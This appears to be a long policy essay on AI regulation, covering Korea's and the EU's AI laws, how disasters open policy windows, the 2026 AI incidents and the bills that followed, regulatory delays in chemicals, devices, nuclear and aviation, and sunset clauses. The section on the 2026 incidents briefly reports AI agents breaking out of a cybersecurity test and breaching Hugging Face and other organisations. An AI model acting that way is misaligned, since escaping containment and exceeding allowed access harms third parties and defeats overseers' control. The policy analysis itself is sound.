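In *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, Schiff (2026) expected major rules to become harder to update once the EU had enacted the AI Act. So far, this has held better for the Act's high-risk category than for the dates attached to it.

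### What the borrowed words cover

So far, the spread of early AI categories has fixed the vocabulary and outline of laws much more than their substance. In January 2026, according to The Korea Herald, Korea's ministry said that no domestic service counted as high-impact, because it read the category as covering only fully automated systems. The Act's definition has no such condition. The ministry also believed that no model anywhere met its criteria for high-performance AI. Outside estimates put the largest training runs above 10^26 operations, so the ministry was presumably applying conditions besides training compute.

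The penalties differ even more. Korea's fines stop at 30 million won, about $20,000, and companies normally pay only if they ignore an order to correct a problem. Breaking the EU's high-risk rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Vietnam has borrowed more of the EU law's substance than Korea has. Like the EU, it requires providers of high-risk systems to assess whether those systems conform to the rules.

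AI laws that use the same words can still cover different companies. At a Seoul seminar reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026), the lawyer Kang Ji-won described a bank that builds its own AI to assess loans. Korea's AI Basic Act regulates businesses that "provide" AI, and the bank could argue that it provides only loans. It might then never have to tell applicants that AI had assessed them. The EU avoids this problem by also regulating organisations that use AI in their work. Kang added that it was unclear whether Korea's "high-impact" category covers setting insurance premiums, whereas the EU's list names life and health insurance. He asked for a clearer law but did not claim that banks were exempt.

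These gaps make Korea's category easier to change for now, because few companies have spent much on it. In a survey that Mok cites, 98 percent of 101 Korean AI start-ups had no system for complying. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reported in July, on the day amendments on public purchasing and support for vulnerable users took effect, that industry was still questioning the criteria for high-impact AI. The grace period could end as early as January 2027. If the ministry then starts enforcing the Act, companies will have to spend money complying with one reading of the category, which will give some of them a reason to defend it.

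## Crises and whether AI incidents end light rules

Light rules can last for decades when nothing dramatic happens, as the American law on dietary supplements has. After a disaster, a legislature may take only months to pass a law it had refused for years. People who support disclosure laws now and stricter rules later are partly counting on this, because a serious AI incident is the event most likely to bring those stricter rules. The incidents of 2026 are a first test of whether AI incidents have this effect.

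### How a disaster opens a policy window

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that three things must coincide before a law changes much. Officials must see a problem, specialists must have a workable proposal, and politicians must want to act. Each develops at its own pace, and they come together only for short periods, which Kingdon called windows. Many windows open, but most close before anyone can use them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that the proposal may have to exist in advance, because attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can design a solution.

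A disaster can create an opportunity for policy change by bringing a problem to everyone's attention at once. Thomas Birkland, who studies disaster policy, calls this a potential focusing event. By his definition, as described in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), such an event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or shows that harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public almost simultaneously.

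A contest over blame usually follows a crisis. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that interest groups often try to expand the issue or contain it. Reformers may blame weak rules, which makes their existing bill look like the remedy, while the industry may call the event a freak accident. If the reformers win, legislators tend to adopt whatever bill is already drafted.

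The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. In *After Disaster*, Birkland (1997) credits public outrage over the visible damage with ending a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, because its effects were intangible and the debate over nuclear power was already polarised.

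In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (2014), the historian Edward Balleisen lists factors that separate significant regulatory changes after a crisis from cosmetic ones. They include whether the government had already invested in reforms that had stalled, how bad the harm was, whether there were clear villains and victims, and whether people felt that it could happen to them. A persuasive account of the crisis or a series of similar events also helps bring about significant change.

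### From disaster to law

| Disaster | Change in the law | Time between them | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, in US headlines from July 1962 | Drug amendments, October 1962 | 87 days | A Senate bill from 1961 |
| Piper Alpha, July 1988 | UK safety-case regulations, 1992 | Over four years | Safety reports for onshore chemical plants |
| Exxon Valdez, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | 17 months | Fourteen years of stalled legislation |
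| Enron's bankruptcy, December 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act, July 2002 | 8 months | Proposals on auditors' independence |
| Deepwater Horizon, April 2010 | US offshore safety-management rule, October 2010 | 6 months | A proposed rule and a voluntary industry standard |
| Sandy Hook school shooting, December 2012 | Senate blocked wider background checks, April 2013 | None | Proposals for wider background checks |

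Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe malformations in about 10,000 children, most of them outside the United States. The FDA had never approved it, because a reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety evidence inadequate. Senator Estes Kefauver had been working on a bill about drug prices and effectiveness, but a committee had weakened it. After *The Washington Post* reported Kelsey's story in July 1962, Congress strengthened the bill and passed it.

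The 1962 amendments barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it, whereas under the 1938 law an application took effect automatically if the FDA did not object in time. The amendments also made companies prove that a new drug worked. This requirement would not have kept thalidomide off the market, since thalidomide was an effective sedative. Reformers wanted it for other reasons and used a safety scandal to pass it.

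An explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. The British government asked a judge, Lord Cullen, to hold a public inquiry, and he reported in November 1990. He recommended that every operator submit a safety case, a documented argument that it had identified the major hazards and controlled them. Regulations adopted this in 1992, and from November 1995 no existing platform could operate without a case the regulator had accepted. British chemical plants had been submitting similar reports since the 1980s, which gave Cullen a working model. His reform was the slowest in the table, but it brought a whole industry to the proof-of-safety stage.

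The United States responded differently to a similar disaster. An explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people and caused a large oil spill. Ten months earlier, the Department of the Interior had proposed making operators adopt four parts of a safety-management standard that the industry had written for voluntary use. BP, which owned the well, had objected that voluntary programmes were working. The October 2010 rule made the whole standard compulsory, but operators, unlike those in Britain, still did not have to prove their safety before drilling. In January 2011, a presidential commission recommended an approach closer to the North Sea's, but it was not adopted. Balleisen wondered whether the American response was only cosmetic. That seems too harsh, because the rule made a voluntary standard binding, but the industry's own text did limit what the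 rule required.

It took a second scandal to pass Sarbanes-Oxley. The House passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002, and a stronger Senate bill seemed to be losing momentum until the telephone company WorldCom admitted in June that it had hidden $3.8 billion of costs. The Senate approved the stronger bill 97 to 0 three weeks later. Some of the law's content was older, since the SEC had tried in 2000 to stop accounting firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audited.

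A terrible event and a ready proposal are not always enough to change the law. After a gunman killed 20 children and 6 adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, a bipartisan plan for wider background checks on gun buyers got 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on highly divisive subjects, more attention can lead each side to promote its own account of the problem. New York and Connecticut tightened their gun laws within four months, which they could do because federal law did not bar stricter state rules.

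These cases cannot show how often disasters lead to regulation, because historians tend to choose disasters that did. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) compares ten cases in offshore oil, nuclear power and finance, most of which brought some regulatory change. Its closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, names Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as disasters that may have brought little change, and notes that Congress created the Acid Rain Program in 1990 without a preceding crisis.

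Waiting would not be safe even if disasters reliably led to tighter rules. In the invented example of waiting and early mandates, suppose a disaster made tightening certain but the late law prevented only half of the later harm. The loss from waiting would be 14, compared with 12 for a perfect mandate that the legislature could certainly repeal if it proved unnecessary. If the legislature had only an even chance of repealing it, the loss from the mandate would be 16, and waiting would be better.

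### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic admitted that its models had breached three organisations during tests, and OpenAI reported further incidents in September.

The July breach fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event because it was sudden and unusual and suggested that worse could happen. It was weaker by Balleisen's criteria, since nobody died, the main victim was a company that few voters knew, and the harm was almost as intangible as at Three Mile Island. The later disclosures probably made the breach more influential, because DeLeo and colleagues cite research that single events tend not to open policy windows, while repeated experience of a problem does.

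| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal force | Already under way before the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Not in public |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes, as a June draft |
| About early August | Federal framework for reviewing models before release | Voluntary | Yes, under an order of 2 June |
| August and September | Pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic | Company decisions | No |
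| 9 September | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Binding law | Yes, as bills of 2025 |
| September | Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI | Senate oversight | No |
| 18 September | Governor Newsom's order on AI verification | Binding on state agencies | Partly, since it sped up SB 813 and AB 1405 |
| 25 September | US–China channel for AI incidents | Diplomatic agreement | Unclear |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Voluntary | Apparently not |
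| 30 September | Confirmation of an FTC investigation | Existing law | Accounts differ |
| October | Super Intelligence Force | Federal coordination | No |
| By 4 December | SAFE and MONITOR proposals, revised FRONTIER Act | Proposals | Partly |

The companies acted fastest. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported in September that the company had paused training of its latest models after further incidents. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks. The companies probably would not have paused without the incidents, but no law required them to, so each decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

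Hawley opened his inquiry because of the breach, but the cause of the FTC investigation is less clear. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes it as part of an increase in enforcement after the summer's incidents, whereas Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI's disclosure. The FTC can compel testimony and documents, but it is examining possible violations of existing consumer law. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned against letting companies use safety fears to obtain rules that would shut out competitors.

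Two of the strictest measures came before the breach. Illinois enacted compulsory audits on 6 July, five days before the attack began. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) says that President Trump's order of 2 June had already asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported the completion of the framework for these reviews in the summer. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) suggests that the order responded to the cybersecurity risks of new models. The models' capabilities may therefore have alarmed officials before any of them caused a public incident.

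The review arrangement is formally voluntary, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system. It may be the closest the United States has come in practice to requiring proof of safety for AI. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A later president could also easily drop the arrangement, because it rests on an executive order and company cooperation.

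California's September statutes would probably have passed without the incidents, since legislators had been working on them since 2025. The incidents more likely led to Newsom's later order, which sped up both laws. His advisers later proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous models.

The clearest response abroad was a diplomatic channel for discussing AI incidents, which the United States and China announced after their presidents met in September. A British parliamentary committee called for a comprehensive AI bill the same month, but the committee was mainly concerned with human rights, so the American incidents may have had little to do with its call.

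### What is binding by December

By 4 December, 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure, Congress had passed no law in response. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a federal law should contain or whether it should override state laws. The delay does not yet prove failure, since only the drug amendments, among the American measures in the table of disasters, took less than 136 days.

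The White House Accord sets deadlines but imposes no legal duties. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the federal Super Intelligence Force has told AI developers to report incidents, and its own report is due in February. A developer that ignored the accord or the reporting instruction would risk angering the administration but would not break any federal AI statute.

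Voluntary promises can still acquire some legal weight. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that they may shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. If a model injured somebody, a court might ask why the developer had skipped an audit that its largest competitors accepted. This could give the Accord some lasting effect, but courts would then judge what is reasonable by starting from an agreement that the companies themselves accepted.

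The proposals in Congress have changed much more than the law. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. By December there were two stronger alternatives. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three:

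| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block dangerous models | Yes | Yes, with approval compulsory before release | Yes, and models must meet government standards |
| Stricter state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |
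| Bipartisan support | Not formally | No | Yes |

The MONITOR Act would move federal law straight to the proof-of-safety stage. The SAFE draft would also let officials limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE draft the strongest of the three. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, they would start in December 2028.

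The incidents are probably one of several reasons for this shift. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that a separate bipartisan Senate bill resulted mainly from the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who had warned about losing control of AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Some of them may have been thinking about electricity bills. The Democrats' victory then gave control of the agenda to a party already more willing to regulate.

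Nat Purser of the auditing research institute AVERI told AP she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress, partly because of public interest and pressure from state laws. It is reasonable to expect bills to reach a vote, but passing one is harder because Democrats will still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump resists anything that might slow the industry.

### Writing the last accident into law

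A rule written in a crisis can also put the wrong lesson into law. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912 with too few lifeboats, Congress passed a law in 1915 requiring more. That summer the *Eastland*, a Chicago passenger steamer with a history of instability, took on extra boats and rafts. Weeks later it rolled over beside its dock, killing 844 people. The historian George Hilton blamed the added weight, although the ship might eventually have capsized without it.

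Financial regulators have made similar mistakes. The economist Arnold Kling titled one chapter of his study of the 2008 crash "Past Crises Make Bad Policy". In the 1980s, many American savings banks failed because they held long-term home loans at fixed interest rates while paying rising rates to their depositors. Regulators then encouraged lenders to sell their loans as securities. This made lenders less vulnerable to rising rates, but it also helped build the market in mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008.

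Crisis laws can also include old ideas that do not fit the crisis. The law professor Roberta Romano argued in 2005 that Congress had filled the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 with reforms that campaigners had long favoured, despite little evidence that they would prevent fraud. The SEC estimated that a rule on companies' internal controls would cost each company about $91,000 a year, but a survey of large companies put the average first-year cost at over $4 million. The law's defenders reply that financial reporting improved. Congress did not repeal the rule, but in 2010 it exempted small companies from the costly audit requirement. In 2012 it exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years. Congress can therefore revise parts of a crisis law, though in this case it took eight years to start.

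The AI Kill Switch Act shows how badly a quickly introduced bill can fit the accident that prompted it. The bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so they probably had much of the text ready. An incident would count only if it occurred "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the bill would cover only systems that companies offer to others (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*). The July breach began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill also relies on a training cost threshold of $100 million, much like the one in California's SB 1047, which DeepSeek's cheap models soon made seem outdated.

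Adding a containment rule for test environments would address the July breach more directly, and it would be useful because several companies have now had similar failures. But it would not address stolen weights or AI help with making biological weapons. If legislators relied on it alone, the next accident could come from a hazard it doesn't cover. Lord Cullen's reform was less vulnerable to this mistake because it required each operator to look for all the major hazards on its own platform, not only those that had destroyed Piper Alpha.

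Cullen also had two years to find out what had gone wrong, more time than a legislature has when it rushes to pass reforms after a crisis. Balleisen and colleagues therefore recommend standing expert agencies that investigate crises and propose reforms, and Balleisen's presentation gives the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, as one model. The United States has no equivalent for AI. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House is meant to respond quickly to incidents, according to Lau and colleagues, but it will depend on its members' contacts in industry and government. It would have no power of its own to make developers hand over records.

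## How long other industries took to change regulatory stage

A crisis that forces a change in the law may come late or not at all, so it matters how long a regime can last after officials have admitted that it works badly. Four American cases, in chemicals, medical devices, nuclear power and aviation, give a rough measure. In each case, the period runs from when an official body clearly faulted the old rules to when binding law changed.

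### Grandfathering and sunk compliance

New laws often exempt products already on sale, which is called grandfathering. Legislators do this because checking everything at once would overwhelm the regulator, and because existing companies would otherwise fight the bill. But newcomers must pay to comply, which gives the exempt companies an advantage and a reason to resist any later law that would end the exemption.

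Companies that have already paid to comply with a rule can also slow change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that setting up under either an old rule or a better one costs 8, and that complying then costs 2 a year under the old rule and 1 a year under the better one. A newcomer would choose the better rule, but a company already set up under the old one would need eight years of savings to recover the cost of switching. It may reasonably prefer the old rule even if nobody would write that rule today.

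### Chemicals

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days ahead, but it did not have to test the chemical. The EPA could restrict chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk". About 62,000 chemicals were already in use when the agency began its reviews in 1979, and their makers had no general duty to test them. *TSCA 2.0* (Schmidt, 2016) quotes a former EPA official as saying that these chemicals "were essentially grandfathered".

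The EPA could order tests on an old chemical only by writing a regulation. To justify one, it had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that people might have substantial exposure to it, and it often lacked the data to show either. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) found that the EPA had reviewed about 1,200 of the old chemicals and was adding about 100 a year, while more than 16,000 were of potential concern. At that pace, reviewing 16,000 would take 160 years. A testing rule could cost the agency between $68,500 and $234,000, so rules for all 16,000 would have cost roughly $1.1 billion to $3.7 billion.

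Restricting a chemical was even harder. In 1989 the EPA banned nearly all products containing asbestos, which causes cancer. A federal appeals court threw out the ban in 1991 because the agency had not properly considered less burdensome measures, such as warning labels. The EPA did not attempt another comprehensive ban under the old law.

GAO told Congress in September 1994 that the Act's legal standards were so high that they usually discouraged the EPA from using its powers. The count here starts in 1994, although GAO (1984) had already described the work on existing chemicals as a low priority. Twelve years after the 1994 report, Stephenson (2006) told senators in *Chemical Regulation* that the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals since 1976.

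Reform bills appeared in Congress from 2005, but the chemical industry and Republicans opposed them. Denison (2016), in *Why passage of the Lautenberg Act is a really big deal*, dates the industry's change of mind to 2009. He worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigned for reform, and he credits advocates who had persuaded states and retailers to impose their own restrictions on chemicals. Industry representatives similarly told Schmidt that companies struggled to sell one product under many different state laws. In 2013 Senator Frank Lautenberg, a Democrat, and Senator David Vitter, an ally of the industry, introduced the first bipartisan bill. President Obama signed its successor in June 2016, almost 22 years after GAO's report.

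The 2016 law moved new chemicals close to the proof-of-safety stage, because a company must now wait for the EPA to make a safety finding before it starts production. The agency can order tests directly and no longer has to choose the least burdensome restriction. In return, Congress limited the states. They kept the measures they took before 22 April 2016, but without a waiver they cannot restrict uses that the EPA has found safe. State laws had helped persuade the industry to negotiate, so if the 2016 law also becomes outdated, the pressure for another reform will probably be weaker. A federal ceiling on state AI laws would weaken the pressure to reform federal AI law in the same way.

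Practice has changed more slowly than the law, and ten years after the reform, courts are still settling what it requires. National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that the EPA was falling further behind its deadlines. In June it had 571 notices and applications waiting for review, and it was under a court order to finish ten risk evaluations by the end of the year. In September the Fifth Circuit, which had rejected the asbestos ban, struck down a rule prohibiting most uses of the solvent methylene chloride. According to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA* (2026), the judges held that the EPA must assess each use of a chemical separately and had not justified a near-complete ban. In May, a different appeals court had sent back a rule on a flame retardant because the EPA had not justified leaving some sources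 of exposure unregulated.

### Medical devices

Congress extended the FDA's powers over medical devices in May 1976, after a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield had injured thousands of women. Makers of the riskiest new devices must now prove that they are safe and effective. Most moderate-risk devices take a shorter route, called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a "predicate" device already legally on sale. The original predicates were devices on the market before the 1976 law, most of which the FDA had never assessed.

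A device that enters the market this way can become the predicate for another, so the 1976 exemption can extend to later generations of devices. In 2010 DePuy recalled a metal hip implant that failed too often. Researchers Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg later traced its chain of predicates through 95 earlier devices, some designed before 1976. Under the chemicals law, by contrast, old substances stayed exempt, but new ones could not gain an exemption through them.

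The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the 510(k) route. In July 2011 its panel reported that comparing a device with a predicate could not establish that the device was safe and effective, and advised the FDA to design a new system. The panel did not say that devices on sale were generally dangerous. The FDA immediately said it did not want to abolish 510(k), and the device industry agreed. In 2012 Congress kept the route and made the FDA withdraw draft guidance that would have required new submissions for more changes to existing devices.

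The companies had a lot to lose. In 2025 the FDA's standard fee was about $541,000 for a full application and $24,000 for a 510(k), and the clinical evidence for a full application can cost far more than the fee. The 510(k) route also has a reasonable defence, since a full trial for each new version of a syringe would waste money and delay small improvements. The panel had not designed a replacement, so it is hard to say that a better system was available and that only switching costs prevented its adoption.

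The FDA has instead made smaller changes. In 2016 it required makers of metal-on-metal hip replacements to apply for full approval. In 2019 it began letting makers of certain familiar devices compare their products with published performance standards instead of an old device. More than fifteen years after the panel's report, 510(k) is still the usual route for moderate-risk devices.

Developers who follow the EU's Code of Practice may similarly skip outside evaluation of a new model if they show that it is at least as safe as a reference model. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can serve as the reference if the developer knows it well and there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Any other reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment, which should prevent the long chains of comparison that 510(k) allows.

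### Nuclear licensing

American reactor companies have needed a regulator's approval before building since the 1950s, so this case concerns how they prove safety. Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations, under which all but two of today's reactors were licensed, sets detailed requirements for large reactors cooled by ordinary water. Part 52, added in 1989, lets a company apply for one licence to build and operate a plant, but it was written largely for the same type of reactor. Under a risk-informed approach, engineers estimate how likely each kind of accident is and how much harm it would do, and regulators concentrate on those that add most to the total risk.

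In 1995 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a policy of using these estimates more widely, partly to remove unnecessary conservatism from its rules. In 2006 it asked the public about a new set of rules, Part 53, that would suit any type of reactor. In 2007 it postponed the idea until it had more experience with a specific new design. Owners of existing plants already had licences and little use for another licensing route, and hardly anybody was ready to build a reactor that needed one.

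That changed when start-ups began to develop reactors cooled by gas, molten salt or liquid metal, which Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) says do not fit neatly into the old rules. In 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to write a new framework by the end of 2027. The Commission approved Part 53 on 25 March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April, more than a year before the deadline but about 31 years after the 1995 policy. The delay is 20 years if counted from the 2006 consultation and seven if counted from the 2019 law.

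Part 53 is in force but voluntary, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that Parts 50 and 52 remain available. The NRC took the same approach in 1988, when it allowed realistic cooling models without abolishing the old method. Existing companies have little reason to fight a reform they can ignore. In July 2026 the Commission proposed rewriting parts of the older rules to match Part 53, and POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes its chairman as saying that "the name of the game right now is optionality".

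A new framework can also look incomplete very quickly. By spring 2026, the NRC had proposed a separate Part 57 for very small reactors after deciding that the broader Part 53 did not suit them, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that by October the NRC had also amended Part 53 so that companies could use results from government demonstration reactors.

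Some people who wanted a more scientific method will not like all of Part 53. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) points out that the NRC dropped a proposed duty to keep the public's radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" after a presidential order told it to reconsider that principle. Replacing outdated prescriptive rules gives an administration an opportunity to relax other requirements at the same time.

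### Aviation safety management

A safety management system requires an airline to look for hazards in its own operations, reduce the risks, check whether its measures work and name a responsible executive. Frontier developers make similar promises in their safety frameworks. The main difference is that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must accept the airline's plan and can inspect how the airline carries it out, whereas California does not approve developers' frameworks.

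In January 2007 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, recommended that the FAA require airlines to have safety management systems. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, gave its member countries a deadline of January 2009 to do so. The FAA missed that deadline and ran a voluntary programme instead. Airlines worried, among other things, that their internal hazard reports could become evidence in lawsuits.

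In February 2009 a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Investigators mainly blamed the captain's reaction to a stall warning, but Congress responded by ordering several reforms that were already under discussion, including safety management systems. In August 2010 it gave the FAA two years to issue a rule on these systems. The FAA issued the rule in January 2015, about two and a half years late, and gave airlines until 2018 to comply. The change took eight years from the recommendation.

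Charter airlines later went through much the same process. In 2016, after a charter jet crash in Ohio killed nine people, the crash investigators recommended extending the duty to them. Congress ordered the FAA in 2020 to cover aircraft manufacturers too, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The FAA's April 2024 rule covers both groups and air-tour operators, and gives existing companies until May 2027 to comply. Extending the existing airline rule to charter operators took the FAA almost as long as writing it had.

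### Comparing the delays

The table adds four regimes from earlier sections. Its start dates are the least certain entries, because officials rarely announce on one day that a regime has failed.

| Regime | Official finding against it | Change in binding law | Delay in years | Direction | Disaster that led to the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | GAO, 1994 | 2016 | 22 | Stricter | None |
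| Medical devices, 510(k) | Institute of Medicine, 2011 | None so far | 15 and counting | Stricter | None |
| Nuclear licensing | Regulator's policy, 1995 | 2026 | 31 | Away from prescription | None |
| Airline safety management | Crash investigators, 2007 | 2015 | 8 | Stricter | Crash near Buffalo, 2009 |
| Offshore safety, UK | Cullen inquiry, 1990 | 1992 | 2 | Stricter | Piper Alpha, 1988 |
| Credit ratings | Senate staff, 2002 | 2010 | 8 | Away from prescription | Financial crisis, 2008 |
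| Animal testing of drugs | FDA report on outdated tools, 2004 | 2022 | 18 | Away from prescription | None |
| Fuel-economy tests, US standards | EPA's label corrections, 1984 | None so far | 42 and counting | Away from prescription | None |

The three regulatory changes that followed a disaster took two to eight years, and the three that did not took 18 to 31 years. The other two regimes are still in place 15 and 42 years after the finding.

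The direction of change seems to matter less than whether a disaster came first. Completed moves towards strictness took 2, 8 and 22 years, while moves away from prescription took 8, 18 and 31. The gap may reflect disasters rather than outdated prescription being harder to remove, because two of the three moves towards strictness followed a disaster, compared with one of the three in the other direction. Among the changes without a disaster, the stricter chemicals law took 22 years, compared with 18 for animal testing and 31 for nuclear licensing.

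Companies' interests may explain more. Chemical makers came to support a stronger federal law, reactor start-ups needed a new licensing route, and drug developers stood to gain from alternatives to animal tests. By contrast, device makers mostly want to keep 510(k), and carmakers gain little from a fuel-economy test that would lower their scores. Without a disaster, reform seems to have happened only once a large part of the industry wanted it. This suggests that a wasteful AI mandate would be easier to remove than a disclosure law would be to tighten, though tightening also becomes possible if differing state laws make companies want a federal one.

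Several of these figures would change with a different start or end date. The UK's two-year delay is short partly because the official finding came from the inquiry into the disaster, when political attention was already high. The delay for credit ratings would be 21 years if measured to 2023, when the SEC finished removing them from its trading rules. The delay for chemicals would fall to seven years if measured from 2009, when the industry accepted the need for reform.

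The cases are also few, and were chosen because they are well known. People write much more about regimes that lasted too long than about rules an agency updated on schedule, so the typical delay is probably shorter than the ones in the table. The table also omits disasters that changed nothing, such as the Sandy Hook shooting. Seven of the eight cases come from American federal law, where change is unusually hard, and the British case was the fastest. The EU has also replaced its old car test, while American fuel-economy standards still rely on an old one.

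Only one of the eight regimes changed within five years of the official finding against it, and three changed within ten. Many generations of AI models would be released during a similar delay. American states have moved faster on AI than federal agencies did in these cases, but Illinois added its audits before any company had built its business around being exempt from them.

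## Clauses meant to keep rules revisable

Without a disaster to force change, replacing a faulty regime can take decades, so legislators sometimes include ways to revise a law when they write it. They can give a rule an end date, require regular reviews, let an agency decide whom the law covers, tie duties to a future event, or prepare powers that are not yet needed. Each device could help a government correct an early AI law, but several could also weaken a good one.

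### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a provision on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters must therefore win a vote to keep the provision, when normally they would only have to block attempts to change it.

The best-known American example is the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sixteen of its surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, after two short extensions, Congress made fourteen of them permanent and extended the other two to the end of 2009. One of those two, Section 215, let the FBI obtain business records. Congress kept extending it until Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed in 2013 that officials were using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Section 215 lapsed on 1 June 2015, and the next day Congress revived it in a law that ended the bulk collection.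 It lapsed again in March 2020, when the two chambers failed to agree on a renewal. The expiry dates therefore had little effect until new evidence gave opponents bargaining power.

A sunset clause can also end a rule that most people want. In 1994 Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The ban lapsed in September 2004 without a House vote on renewal, although polls showed majority support for it.

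American states have used end dates more widely, mostly for agencies. Colorado began in 1976, and about 35 states followed within five years. Staff typically study an agency before its end date, and the legislature then decides whether to keep it. The political scientist Richard Kearney reported in 1990 that about a dozen states had since repealed or suspended these "sunset" laws. The reviews took a lot of time and closed few important agencies. Texas, which has a permanent review staff, has closed about 40 agencies since 1977 and merged or moved about 50 more.

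In Idaho, agency rules expire every year unless the legislature renews them. In 2019 the legislature adjourned without renewing them, and the governor used the lapse to decide which rules to bring back. By December, he said, the state had cut or simplified three-quarters of the rules. Many of those were probably outdated, but nobody had to justify each repeal the way federal agencies must.

The EU's AI Act puts a milder kind of end date on the Commission's power to adjust technical details, such as the compute threshold. The power runs for five years from August 2024. Under the Digital Omnibus, it then renews for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the first term ends. Either body can also revoke it at any time. Renewal by default suits a power meant to keep the law adjustable.

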